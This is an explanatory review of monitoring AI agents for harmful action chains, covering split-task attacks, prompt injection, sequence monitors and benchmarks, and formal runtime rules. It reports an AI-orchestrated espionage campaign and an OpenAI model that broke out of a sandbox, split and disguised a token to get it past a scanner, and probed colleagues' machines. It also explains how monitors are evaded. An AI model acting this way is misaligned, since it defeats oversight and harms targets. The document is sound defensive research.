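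**A user who splits a goal** across several instructions can leave the purpose out of every one. The evidence of harm is then in the combination of instructions, or in the user's lack of authority. Zhang and colleagues designed AGATE on the assumption that the operator who sets the rules and the user who gives the instructions are different people, as in a company. If someone runs an agent on their own computer, they fill both roles, and the operator's rules no longer restrain the user.

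**An injected instruction** arrives in something the agent reads, usually a tool result, and the agent follows it as if the user had written it. Unlike a split task, this attack can include one message in which the harmful goal is explicit, so a per-message filter that scans tool results has a real chance of catching it. If the filter misses that message, the calls that follow may all look ordinary. A reviewer could still notice that the employee asked the agent to send the file to the partner and the agent sent it elsewhere, but only by comparing at least two messages.

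An agent may use unapproved means to pursue a goal that its user really set. One of its steps then conflicts with a limit that someone stated earlier, though the instruction and the result may both look acceptable. A filter that reads the step without the limit cannot detect this conflict.

**Harmless steps can combine to cause harm** without breaking any instruction. Zhang and colleagues describe a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a value from a local file into an internet address record. The value is the server's access credential, and an outsider can read the record. They present this as an attack, but a careless author could write the same guide by mistake. A check can detect the problem only if someone has specified which information must not leave and the check can recognise that information under another name.

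Each of these causes needs a different response. A company can suspend a dishonest employee, remove an injected note, restrict an agent that oversteps its limits, or repair a faulty procedure. If it treated every harmful chain as an attack by the user, it might discipline an employee for something a stranger wrote in a customer record.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a split task. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

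The attackers' software divided each operation into technical tasks for Claude sub-agents. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software tracked the attack's progress and combined the results of several sessions, so a sub-agent could carry out its part without learning the attack's purpose. However, Claude also kept an operation's context across sessions over several days, so some conversations probably contained longer stretches of the attack.

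The attackers also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Several of the tasks, such as collecting passwords and extracting data from other people's systems, would look alarming without an explanation, but security firms do the same things when a client hires them to test its defences. The tasks could therefore satisfy premise 2 if the provider permits such testing. The missing fact was whether the targets had agreed to it. Anthropic's account does not separate the effect of the false story from the effect of splitting the work.

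Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, though the disguise had worked long enough to get the campaign under way. Claude carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter account under the same title, Anthropic puts human involvement at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The first version of this account gave the rate as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) A filter that judges requests one at a time cannot use this evidence, because a request rate can only be measured across several requests.

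Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It has not published the attackers' requests or said when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot judge how innocent the individual tasks looked or how long the attack ran before anyone noticed.

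### OpenAI's long-running model

Similar problems can arise when the user has no harmful intent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught, and the company paused access to it.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was meant to block outside access, then posted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their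 own entries.

Programming agents routinely submit code to GitHub. OpenAI's earlier instruction made this submission wrong, and a filter that checked only the submission would have missed that instruction. The escape from the sandbox is different because an attempt to get around a security restriction can be suspicious in itself. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's first attempt to get a credential through. The model then got it through and openly wrote that it was evading the scanner. A filter that checked this remark would have had clear evidence in a single message.

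OpenAI concludes that monitoring individual actions "no longer suffices" to track the goal of a long run, and it restored access only after adding a monitor that covers the whole run. Its examples support the slightly narrower claim that better checks on single messages might have caught some of these actions, but could not have recognised a breach of an instruction outside that message. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so these breaches become more likely as the instruction gets further back in the history.

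Persistence creates a further difficulty. According to OpenAI, earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying. A filter that keeps no record judges each attempt as if it were the first. If it stops 95% of attempts and its errors are independent, at least one of 20 attempts gets through with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the model repeated the same call, a fixed rule would reject it every time, so the errors would not be independent. A model that varies its approach after each refusal has a new chance of getting through with every attempt. The filter checks the twentieth attempt without taking into account the 19 refusals before it, which would alert a human reviewer.

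## Monitors that read the whole sequence

A sequence monitor takes earlier steps into account when it judges the current one, so it can treat the twentieth attempt to get round a restriction as more suspicious than the first. In a common design, the operator gives a language model the record of a run and a question about that record, and the model returns a score. The wording of the question matters at least as much as the amount of history the monitor reads.

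### View, cadence and score

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three choices:

- **View** is the part of the trace that the monitor reads, such as the latest message, the whole history, or only what users and tools have written.
- **Cadence** is how often it judges, for example after every message or once every ten steps.
- **Score** is what it rates. It may rate the intention behind all the requests together, or only the agent's current action.

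If *σ*ₜ is the score at message *t*, θ the threshold and *C* the set of messages at which the monitor judges, its first flag falls at

*t*\* = min { *t* ∈ *C* : *σ*ₜ ≥ θ }.

If no score reaches θ, the monitor raises no flag. When the operator uses the monitor for blocking, the run stops at *t*\*.

Suppose again that the retailer shares timetables with its delivery partner but never customer records. A monitor that checks the full history before each tool call can stop the theft at call 3. If it checks only at the end of the run, it can detect the theft only after it has happened. A monitor that reads only the employee's instruction has nothing to check but an ordinary request to send a partner some information.

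### An early monitor for split tasks

Chen, Joshi and colleagues tested such a monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). According to Pramod and colleagues, it reads the user's requests so far and estimates, after each new one, the probability that they serve a harmful goal. It stops the conversation once the estimate crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues tried ten models as the monitor and found that a small model did better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost, if its prompt contained worked examples or told it to think step by step. They also found that mixing unrelated harmless requests into harmful tasks made the tasks harder to recognise.

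The test set contained users' requests but no agent actions, so it could not show whether a monitor would notice an agent doing something wrong. The scoring also gave a monitor full credit for flagging the first request of a harmful conversation, before the user had revealed much.

### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, added an agent to 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from Chen and colleagues' collection, each already divided into requests. Gemma 4 26B, a language model from Google, acted as the agent and generated simulated tool results. The researchers also made a second version of each harmful task with harmless requests mixed in.

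The prompt injection traces start from recorded runs in AgentDojo, an existing test suite. Each run was cut just after the agent read the injected instruction, and Gemma wrote the rest. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 of the resulting traces, and in 947 it ignores it and completes the user's task. The benchmark has 6,219 traces in total, including 1,644 that end in a refusal.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations: 14 prompts for general language models and three set-ups of guard models. Four of the prompts show the main differences:

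- The **current-message monitor** reads only the agent's latest message and rates the action in it.
- The **full-history monitor** reads the whole conversation after every message and rates the intention behind the tasks together.
- The **action monitor** reads the same history but judges only at the agent's messages, and rates the agent's current action.
- The **quote monitor** uses two model calls. One picks at least five suspicious or reassuring quotes from the history, and the other scores the quotes and the user's first message without seeing the rest.

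Each monitor gives scores from 1 to 10, and a trace's overall score is the highest that any of its messages receives. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, the researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trace scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(*S*ₕₐᵣₘ > *S*ₛₐfₑ) + ½ P(*S*ₕₐᵣₘ = *S*ₛₐfₑ).

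A monitor that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful trace above every harmless one has an AUC of 1. The researchers also report the share of harmful traces that each monitor flags when at most 10% of harmless traces receive any flag. These are the results with Gemma as the monitor:

| Monitor | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: flagged | Injections: AUC | Injections: flagged |
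|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| Full history | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | no usable threshold |
| Action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Quotes | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 | 99.5% |

On split tasks, the full-history monitor missed about 4% of harmful traces, compared with 22% for the current-message monitor, and it had the higher AUC on all nine models that ran both. Mixing harmless requests into the harmful tasks made little difference. With Gemma, the share of harmful traces flagged fell by one to five percentage points. The current-message monitor benefits from steps that look bad on their own, such as the fraudulent email, and would probably do much worse on tasks like those of Kothamasu and colleagues.

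On injections, the full-history monitor is barely better than chance. Every injection trace contains the injected instruction, including the harmless traces in which the agent ignores it. The monitor rates the instruction as malicious whether or not the agent follows it, and it gave 63% of the harmless traces the top score of 10. Any threshold low enough to flag a trace therefore flags at least 63% of the harmless ones.

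The action monitor gives the same model the same history, but its question is about the agent's current action, which raises the AUC from 0.521 to 0.985. On split tasks, this change lowers the AUC by only 0.008. If a stranger left a note in the retailer's customer records telling the agent to send the file elsewhere, and the agent ignored it, the action monitor would let the handover continue. The retailer would still want to find the note, but a separate scan of tool results can do that without stopping the run.

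Guard models had a similar weakness. Llama Guard 4, from Meta, reached an AUC of 0.913 on split tasks and 0.803 on injections, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard reached 0.897 on split tasks and 0.634 on injections. Their categories describe harmful content, and none covers an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave. Giving Llama Guard the benchmark's list of forbidden behaviour raised its AUC on split tasks to 0.928 but did not help with injections.

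### How generous a 10% budget is

The 10% budget applies to whole traces, so a company with 5,000 harmless agent sessions a day would have to accept up to 500 of them being flagged. Because harmful sessions are rare, almost all flags would be false alarms. Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested had a usable threshold at 10%. At 2%, only one of the six combinations of monitor (current-message, full-history or action) and attack type had a usable threshold on Gemma.

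A monitor can have a high AUC and still have this problem. One prompt from Chen and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.907 on split tasks but gave its top score to 15% of harmless traces, so it could not meet even the 10% budget. An operator should check how many harmless sessions get the top score before relying on a monitor to block anything.

### The harm window

A flag can also come at the wrong time. If a monitor flags the retailer's run at call 1, it interrupts every employee who looks up late orders. If it flags the run at call 4, the copy is already in the partner's storage. To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues mark three points in each harmful trace:

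- *E* is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself.
- *O* is the first message in which it commits to the final harmful goal.
- *O*ₑₓₑ꜀ is the first tool call from *O* onwards, which carries out the goal.

The harm window is *W* = [*E*, *O*ₑₓₑ꜀]. A monitor gets credit for a harmful trace only if its first flag, at *t*\*, falls inside this window. A flag on *O*ₑₓₑ꜀ counts because the monitor can end the run before the harness executes the call. The aim is to maximize P(*t*\* ∈ *W* | harmful) while keeping P(any flag | harmless) at or below 0.1.

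In the run with the fraudulent email, messages are numbered 0 to 71. The agent drafts the email at message 14, but the draft does no harm until it is sent, so *E* is message 25, where the agent commits to sending it. At message 67 the agent announces that it will mail the stolen financial data to the attacker (*O*), and at message 68 it does so (*O*ₑₓₑ꜀). The window from 25 to 68 is unusually long. The median window is 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for injections.

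On split tasks, the best monitor's first flag fell inside the window in only 49.5% of harmful traces. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test traces. When they set the threshold beforehand on a separate tenth of the harmless traces, the figure dropped to 37.8%. The table shows where the first flags fell with these preset thresholds.

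| Monitor (Gemma) | In the window | Too early | Too late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | 37.8% | 52.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| Current message | 33.4% | 43.5% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Action | 21.4% | 74.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Full history | 3.8% | 88.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

Late flags are rare, which is good for preventing harm. Early flags are harder to judge. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 pointed to preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent message or searching for a target's passwords. Two pointed to steps that were already harmful, which means the label had marked the start of the harm too late. One had no good reason. Most operators would want a warning when an agent drafts a fraudulent email, so the share of flags inside the window understates how useful these monitors are.

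The full-history monitor also does poorly partly because of when it gives scores. It scores users' messages as well as the agent's, and it often flags the request just before the agent commits to it. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raises its best figure from 16.6% to 41.0%.

Timing is easier with injections, where the harm starts as soon as the agent obeys the injected instruction. With a preset threshold, the action monitor raised its first flag inside the window in 94.0% of harmful traces.

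### Flags on refused requests

A monitor may also raise an alarm over a run in which the agent behaves well. Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful split tasks and made three copies of each, in which the agent follows the original run up to a certain point and then refuses to continue. The earliest refusal comes at *E*, before the agent has done anything that counts as harmful.

The full-history monitor flagged between 82% and 99% of these earliest refusals on the nine models where it had a usable threshold. It usually scored the refusal message 8 or higher. A refusal names the suspected fraud or theft, and a monitor that rates the intention behind the tasks treats this as confirmation. The action monitor almost never flagged the refusal, but on most models it flagged roughly 30% to 50% of these runs because of the earlier preparation.

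Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on what it is used for. It takes up a reviewer's time and doesn't help decide whether to stop the current run, because the agent was about to stop anyway. But the user did ask for something harmful, and a provider would want to know that when deciding whether to suspend the account.

### How far synthetic traces can be trusted

Gemma wrote every agent message and tool result in the split-task traces, and the researchers told it the harmful goal so it would understand the requests. This could have left clues in the text that a real run would not contain. To check, they regenerated 50 harmful traces without revealing the goal. The full-history monitor's AUC, measured on the first eight messages, hardly changed (0.885 with the goal and 0.881 without). The monitors also ranked similarly when other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, did the judging.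 These checks make it less likely that the main comparison depends on one model's style, but no tools were actually run, and real tool results may be messier.

The timing figures are less well supported. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, decided where *E* falls in the split tasks, and it found no harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful traces. When a model from a different company relabelled 40 traces, the two models chose the same message in 27. They mostly disagreed about whether an action was harmful in itself, and people might disagree about that too.

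The traces are also short. The harmful split tasks average about 30 messages in their original form and 42 with harmless requests mixed in, whereas the longest programming sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected had more than a thousand tool calls. *Classifier context rot* reports that monitors do worse on long transcripts, so tests on short ones probably overestimate how well monitors work.

### The cost of rereading

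A monitor that reads the full history at every step reads the early steps again and again. If a run has *n* steps of *L* tokens each, the total is

*L* + 2*L* + … + *nL* = *L* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

A monitor that rereads the whole sequence after every step processes 10,050,000 tokens over a run of 200 steps of 500 tokens each. Reading the run once takes 100,000 tokens. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, so monitoring a run twice as long takes about four times as many tokens.

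A monitor that reads the history only after every *k* steps avoids most of this reading. It reads *L* · *n*(*n* + *k*)/(2*k*) tokens in total, but the agent can take more steps before the monitor detects a problem.

| Steps between checks | Tokens read | Further steps before the next check, average | Further steps, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,050,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2,050,000 | 2 | 4 |
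| 10 | 1,050,000 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 20 | 550,000 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 50 | 250,000 | 24.5 | 49 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 99.5 | 199 |

Checking after every ten steps costs about a tenth as much as checking after every step. This is acceptable for alerts but not for blocking, because nine out of ten harmful steps would take effect before the monitor read them. The retailer's four calls, for example, would all be over before the first check.

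An operator who wants to block actions can instead run the check only before risky ones. If 10 of the 200 steps upload a file or send an email, and they are evenly spread, checking the history before each of them takes about 550,000 tokens. Checking every 20 steps takes the same number of tokens, but the check can come after a risky action has already run. However, someone has to list the risky tools beforehand, and an agent with a shell can send data out through a tool that looks harmless.

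Monitoring a real session can require more processing than this example. In a typical model call in Zhu and colleagues' data, the history was well over a hundred times as long as the new part, and a monitor that reads everything has to process all of it. Anthropic's self-assessment method avoids some of this rereading.

The monitor's answers also cost money. Pramod and colleagues averaged five answers for each judgement on the models they ran themselves. They also tested whether longer reasoning was worth paying for, using four prompts from Chen and colleagues. With Gemma, step-by-step reasoning produced 49 to 80 times as much text and raised the AUC on split tasks by 0.013 to 0.036. With Qwen3.6 27B, it produced 38 to 113 times as much text and lowered the AUC each time.

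A smaller monitor can save money, but how well it works depends on the threat. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the action monitor still reached an AUC of 0.90 on split tasks, but its AUC on injections was 0.81, down from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model.

### OpenAI's session monitor

After its long-running model broke out of a sandbox and got a credential past a scanner, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole run. The model had split the access token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared for the scanner to match. A monitor that also reads the earlier block and the model's comments can recognise what the fragments are for.

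The monitor checks for signs that the model is trying to bypass a user's instruction or a security limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the run and decides whether it may continue. A false alarm therefore delays the session rather than ending it, if the user is there to respond.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions than before and that it judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It gives no catch rate or false-positive rate. The model may not have attempted the same unwanted action in each replay, because its behavior is partly random and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment perfectly. A replay without incident might therefore mean only that the model behaved better that time.

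The severity ratings are also open to question, since the outcomes were minor partly because the model's attempts failed. In one of the missed cases, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began connecting to its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to connect to machines of other OpenAI employees. In another case, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out.

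OpenAI reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI was still adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Too many interruptions can weaken this kind of safeguard. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. A monitor that pauses only a few suspicious sessions uses people's attention better than a prompt before every action, but it may lose this advantage if most of its alarms are false.

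Asking the user makes sense when the user's own instruction is at risk, as it was at OpenAI. But a user who is the attacker, like the retailer's dishonest employee, would tell the agent to carry on, so the alert has to go to someone else as well.

### Summaries of summaries

Some harm is not visible in any single session. An agent that clicks a button on a website may be testing the site, or it may be one of thousands clicking on advertisements to defraud the companies paying for them. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns. The company developed the method for a feature, launched in October 2024, that lets Claude operate a computer.

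In this method, a language model first condenses each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened as a result. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, rates how harmful it is, and cites typical interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the pattern looks harmful, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others before Anthropic warns or bans the user.

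Summarizing each interaction first avoids most of the rereading. If each of 300 interactions contains 100,000 tokens, the model reads 30 million tokens once to write the summaries. At 300 tokens each, the summaries total 90,000 tokens, which fit into a single request. Because the report comes after the interactions, this method can stop a user from continuing but cannot prevent the first harmful click.

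Sumers and colleagues had members of Anthropic's safeguards team compare summaries of single interactions with the originals. The team judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. These figures do not measure how often the method finds a harmful pattern. A good summary of one interaction can still omit a detail, such as a file name, that matters only when read alongside another summary. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the overall reports is harder to measure. They compared the reports' harm ratings with reviewers' judgements but published no error rates.

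Unlike a fixed set of classifiers, the model can report harm that nobody listed beforehand. For instance, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically mention them. Apart from what known testers did, the most harmful activity Anthropic found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

### Chains across sessions, accounts and providers

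Every sequence monitor depends on someone putting the right messages into one sequence. This can fail even within a single run. If a main agent splits a harmful task among sub-agents, a monitor that follows each sub-agent separately has the same weakness as a per-message filter. Pramod and colleagues recommend monitoring the main agent, whose trace contains every request it gives the sub-agents. An operator who controls all the agents can also merge their traces in chronological order.

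A user can also spread the requests over several sessions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares two ways for a provider to remember a user's earlier requests. One keeps only the most recent requests, so a harmful one is dropped after enough harmless ones. The other keeps the requests that looked most suspicious, however old they are, and still works better than chance when many harmless requests lie between the harmful ones. This second method depends on the harmful requests looking at least slightly suspicious, so it has no basis for keeping the parts of a split task if every part looks ordinary.

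Both methods rely on the provider knowing which requests come from the same user. Sun and colleagues show that without this knowledge, a monitor may be unable to tell coordinated misuse from unrelated requests. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task. The accounts may belong to one person who combines the answers, or to three strangers. If the provider receives exactly the same requests and account data in both cases, any monitor that relies on them must treat the two cases alike. Better models or more computing power cannot change this, because nothing in the data distinguishes the cases.

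The provider may still have indirect evidence, such as the age of the account. If honest users usually make such requests from established accounts, the provider can be stricter with new ones and inconvenience few people. If many honest users also have new accounts, it has to refuse them too in order to stop the attacker. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on tasks of this kind, allowing each to refuse at most 1% of honest requests for the same operations and 0.5% of unrelated honest requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many honest requests.

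*TwinGate* (2026) proposes a defence for traffic that a provider cannot trace to individual users. According to Sun and colleagues, the system searches all recent traffic for requests with a similar purpose and can apply its decision on one of them to the others. *TwinGate* reports much better results than earlier defences. But similarity shows only that people want related things, and Sun and colleagues' argument also applies to monitors that compare requests this way. They conclude that a provider needs further evidence or controls, such as reliable proof of identity, a cost for opening new accounts, or limits on how people can use the answers. Strong identity checks make the service less private and harder to join for honest users too.

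A provider cannot reconstruct a chain if the attacker sends part of it to a competitor, as in the combinations of models that Jones and colleagues studied. A company that monitors its own agents is better placed to do so. The retailer's employees sign in with company accounts, and its harness handles every tool call, no matter which provider's model requested it. The retailer can therefore connect an employee's sessions over several days, but it can't link them to anything the employee does through a private account elsewhere.

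## Fixed rules over the history of actions

The retailer can also stop the theft with a fixed rule: once the agent has read customer records, it may send nothing outside the company without approval. The harness can apply this rule using only the name and destination of each tool call, without asking a model whether the run looks harmful. Because the harness doesn't interpret any text, clever wording doesn't help an attacker get past the rule.

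### The rule as a state machine

To apply the rule, the harness only has to store which of three states the run is in.

| Current state | Agent reads customer records | Manager approves a transfer | Agent sends something outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Allow, move to Closed | No change | Allow |
| Closed | Allow | Move to Approved | Block |
| Approved | Allow, move to Closed | No change | Allow, move to Closed |

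The harness allows every other step and leaves the state unchanged. The support agent starts in Open. Call 1 reads the late orders and moves the run to Closed, and call 2 writes a local file, which doesn't affect the state. Call 3 would send the file outside, so the harness blocks it. If a manager approves the upload, the call goes through and the run returns to Closed, so call 4, the email with the link, needs its own approval.

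This check takes far less computation than a monitor that rereads the conversation, but the state disappears when the session ends. If an employee has the agent save the file today and upload it in a new session tomorrow, the second session starts in Open and the upload goes through.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. One example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, which is the retailer's rule without the approval.

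He calls these state machines security automata. Each has a set of states *Q*, some of which are starting states, a set of possible steps *I*, and a function δ that gives the states that may follow each state and step. The monitor keeps a set *Q*′ of current states, because more than one may fit the run so far. When the program is about to take step *s*, the monitor replaces *Q*′ with

⋃ δ(*q*, *s*), taken over all *q* in *Q*′.

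If the result is empty, the monitor stops the run before *s* happens. In the retailer's machine, a send in the Closed state gives an empty result.

Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that forbid something bad. These rules meet three conditions:

- Each run either obeys or breaks the rule by itself, whatever other runs are possible.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
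- Every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps.

The retailer's rule meets all three, and Basin et al. (2012) place history-based access rules in general in this class. A rule that the agent must eventually tell every affected customer about the delay is different, because a run in which the agent hasn't yet told them all can still comply. Stopping that run would only ensure that the remaining customers are never told. Such omissions are common. On one safety test for coding agents that Shah and Kathrotia cite, neglected duties outnumbered forbidden actions.

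A monitor also cannot enforce every safety property. If the retailer requires the agent to withdraw the partner's link within 24 hours, a monitor can stop the agent from acting but cannot keep the deadline from passing.

The theory also assumes that every relevant step reaches the monitor and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor's state. Schneider warns that someone has to identify every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. The retailer's definition of "send" therefore has to include shell commands.

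### Leaks that one run cannot reveal

Suppose the agent reads the customer records and then emails the partner: "Start with the northern route." The agent may have picked the route at random, or it may pick the northern route whenever a certain customer is behind on payments. The email is the same in both cases and contains no customer data. To know whether it reveals anything about the records, an investigator would have to know what the agent would have written if the records had been different.

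Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, make this distinction precise. A run *t* breaks the rule against sending after reading if it has a read at some step *i* and a send at a later step *j*, so the run itself settles the matter. Noninterference is a stricter requirement: secret inputs must have no effect on what outsiders can observe. If *T* is the set of all runs that a system can produce, one version of it requires that

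for every *t* in *T*, there is a *t*′ in *T* with no secret inputs and the same public events.

Whether a run *t* is acceptable therefore depends on the other runs in *T*, and no record of *t* contains those runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty.

A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than necessary, such as blocking every outside message after the agent has read the records. This rule blocks the route email whether or not the email reveals anything, but it also blocks every harmless message, which would make many agents useless.

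### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is less drastic because it labels the data instead of restricting the whole run. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. Each piece of data carries a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it, and an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted.

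When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If support and warehouse staff may read the customer records, and they and the partner may read the timetable, then only support and warehouse staff may read a file that contains both. FIDES checks labels just before a tool call. It can block a transfer if any recipient lacks permission to read the data, or an important action if untrusted text may have influenced it. If the label is stored with the file, the check also works when the upload happens in a later session.

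But labels spread quickly. Once the model has read a customer's note, anything it writes may depend on that note, so the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the agent can no longer send email. FIDES avoids this by storing the note in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the note. If it needs information about the contents, it can query a second model that has no tools, and the system can restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker can still influence that answer, but has little room to pass an instruction through a single bit.

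CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) belongs to the same family. Shah and Kathrotia group it with FIDES under control-flow isolation, which keeps untrusted text from determining what the agent does next.

FIDES stops data from flowing directly to the wrong reader, but it does not stop hints in the agent's choice of actions, such as the route email. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee over noninterference, which they say would essentially mean forbidding the agent to write anything public after reading anything secret.

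Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An ordinary agent fell for 152 prompt injections. The agent with policy checks on fell for none, but it also completed fewer tasks without an attack.

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
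| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES scored between 16 and 46 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent. Some of this loss occurred because the model had trouble with variables, and the travel score rose from 41% to 68% when OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, was used instead. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

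The perfect security score depends on how the data was labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. A company has to choose its labels without knowing which fields an attack will use.

Labels can also cause problems when the harness shortens the history. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted message makes the whole summary untrusted. If the label is lost instead, a stranger's claim may later be mistaken for an authorised instruction. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents' long-term memory in which the second problem occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

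### Rules written for each task

A fixed rule that suits one task may block another. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a Google system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task. The model receives only the user's instruction and the tool descriptions, so text that the agent reads later normally can't influence the policy. But if the user delegates the choice of tasks, for example to a to-do list, the system generates part of the policy from the list, and anyone who can edit the list can add harmful tasks.

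Suppose a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. The policy might require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a payment only if the recipient and amount match one of last week's entries. Sapien turns this policy into a state machine much like Schneider's, but stores the results of earlier calls along with each state. If no current combination of state and stored results permits a call, Sapien blocks it and returns the reason to the agent.

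Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For the security test, they assumed that an attacker controlled the agent completely, and counted an attack as blocked only if no permitted sequence of calls could achieve its goal. This is a much harsher test than planting an injection and seeing whether the agent obeys. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools for each task, which ignores arguments and history.

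| Test | Attacks blocked by tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien | Effect of Sapien on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 97 short tasks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% | 1 to 5 fewer completed |
| Toolathlon, 108 longer tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% | Success rate within 4% of the unrestricted agent's |

The tool list does badly on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs. Adding conditions on arguments and history doubles the share of attacks blocked, but about 75 of the 212 attacks remain possible. The loss of usefulness is small and clearly lower than with FIDES, although the models are also much newer. Most of the loss occurs because the model that writes the policy guesses wrongly about data it has not seen. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury".

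Sapien does not evaluate the user's instruction, so the policy will permit the upload if the retailer's dishonest employee asks for it. A policy that specifies the destination would probably stop a stranger's note from redirecting the file.

### General rules on recorded runs

A company that doesn't want a new policy for every task might hope that a few general rules are enough. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five on recorded runs. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending something out. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, the rule on deletion reads

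□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*)),

or "whenever the agent takes a destructive action, someone must have approved it before".

On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the five rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In banking, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. AgentDojo does not let the user approve actions, so the rules flagged every risky type of action. These results are therefore weak evidence of how such rules would perform at a company that records approvals.

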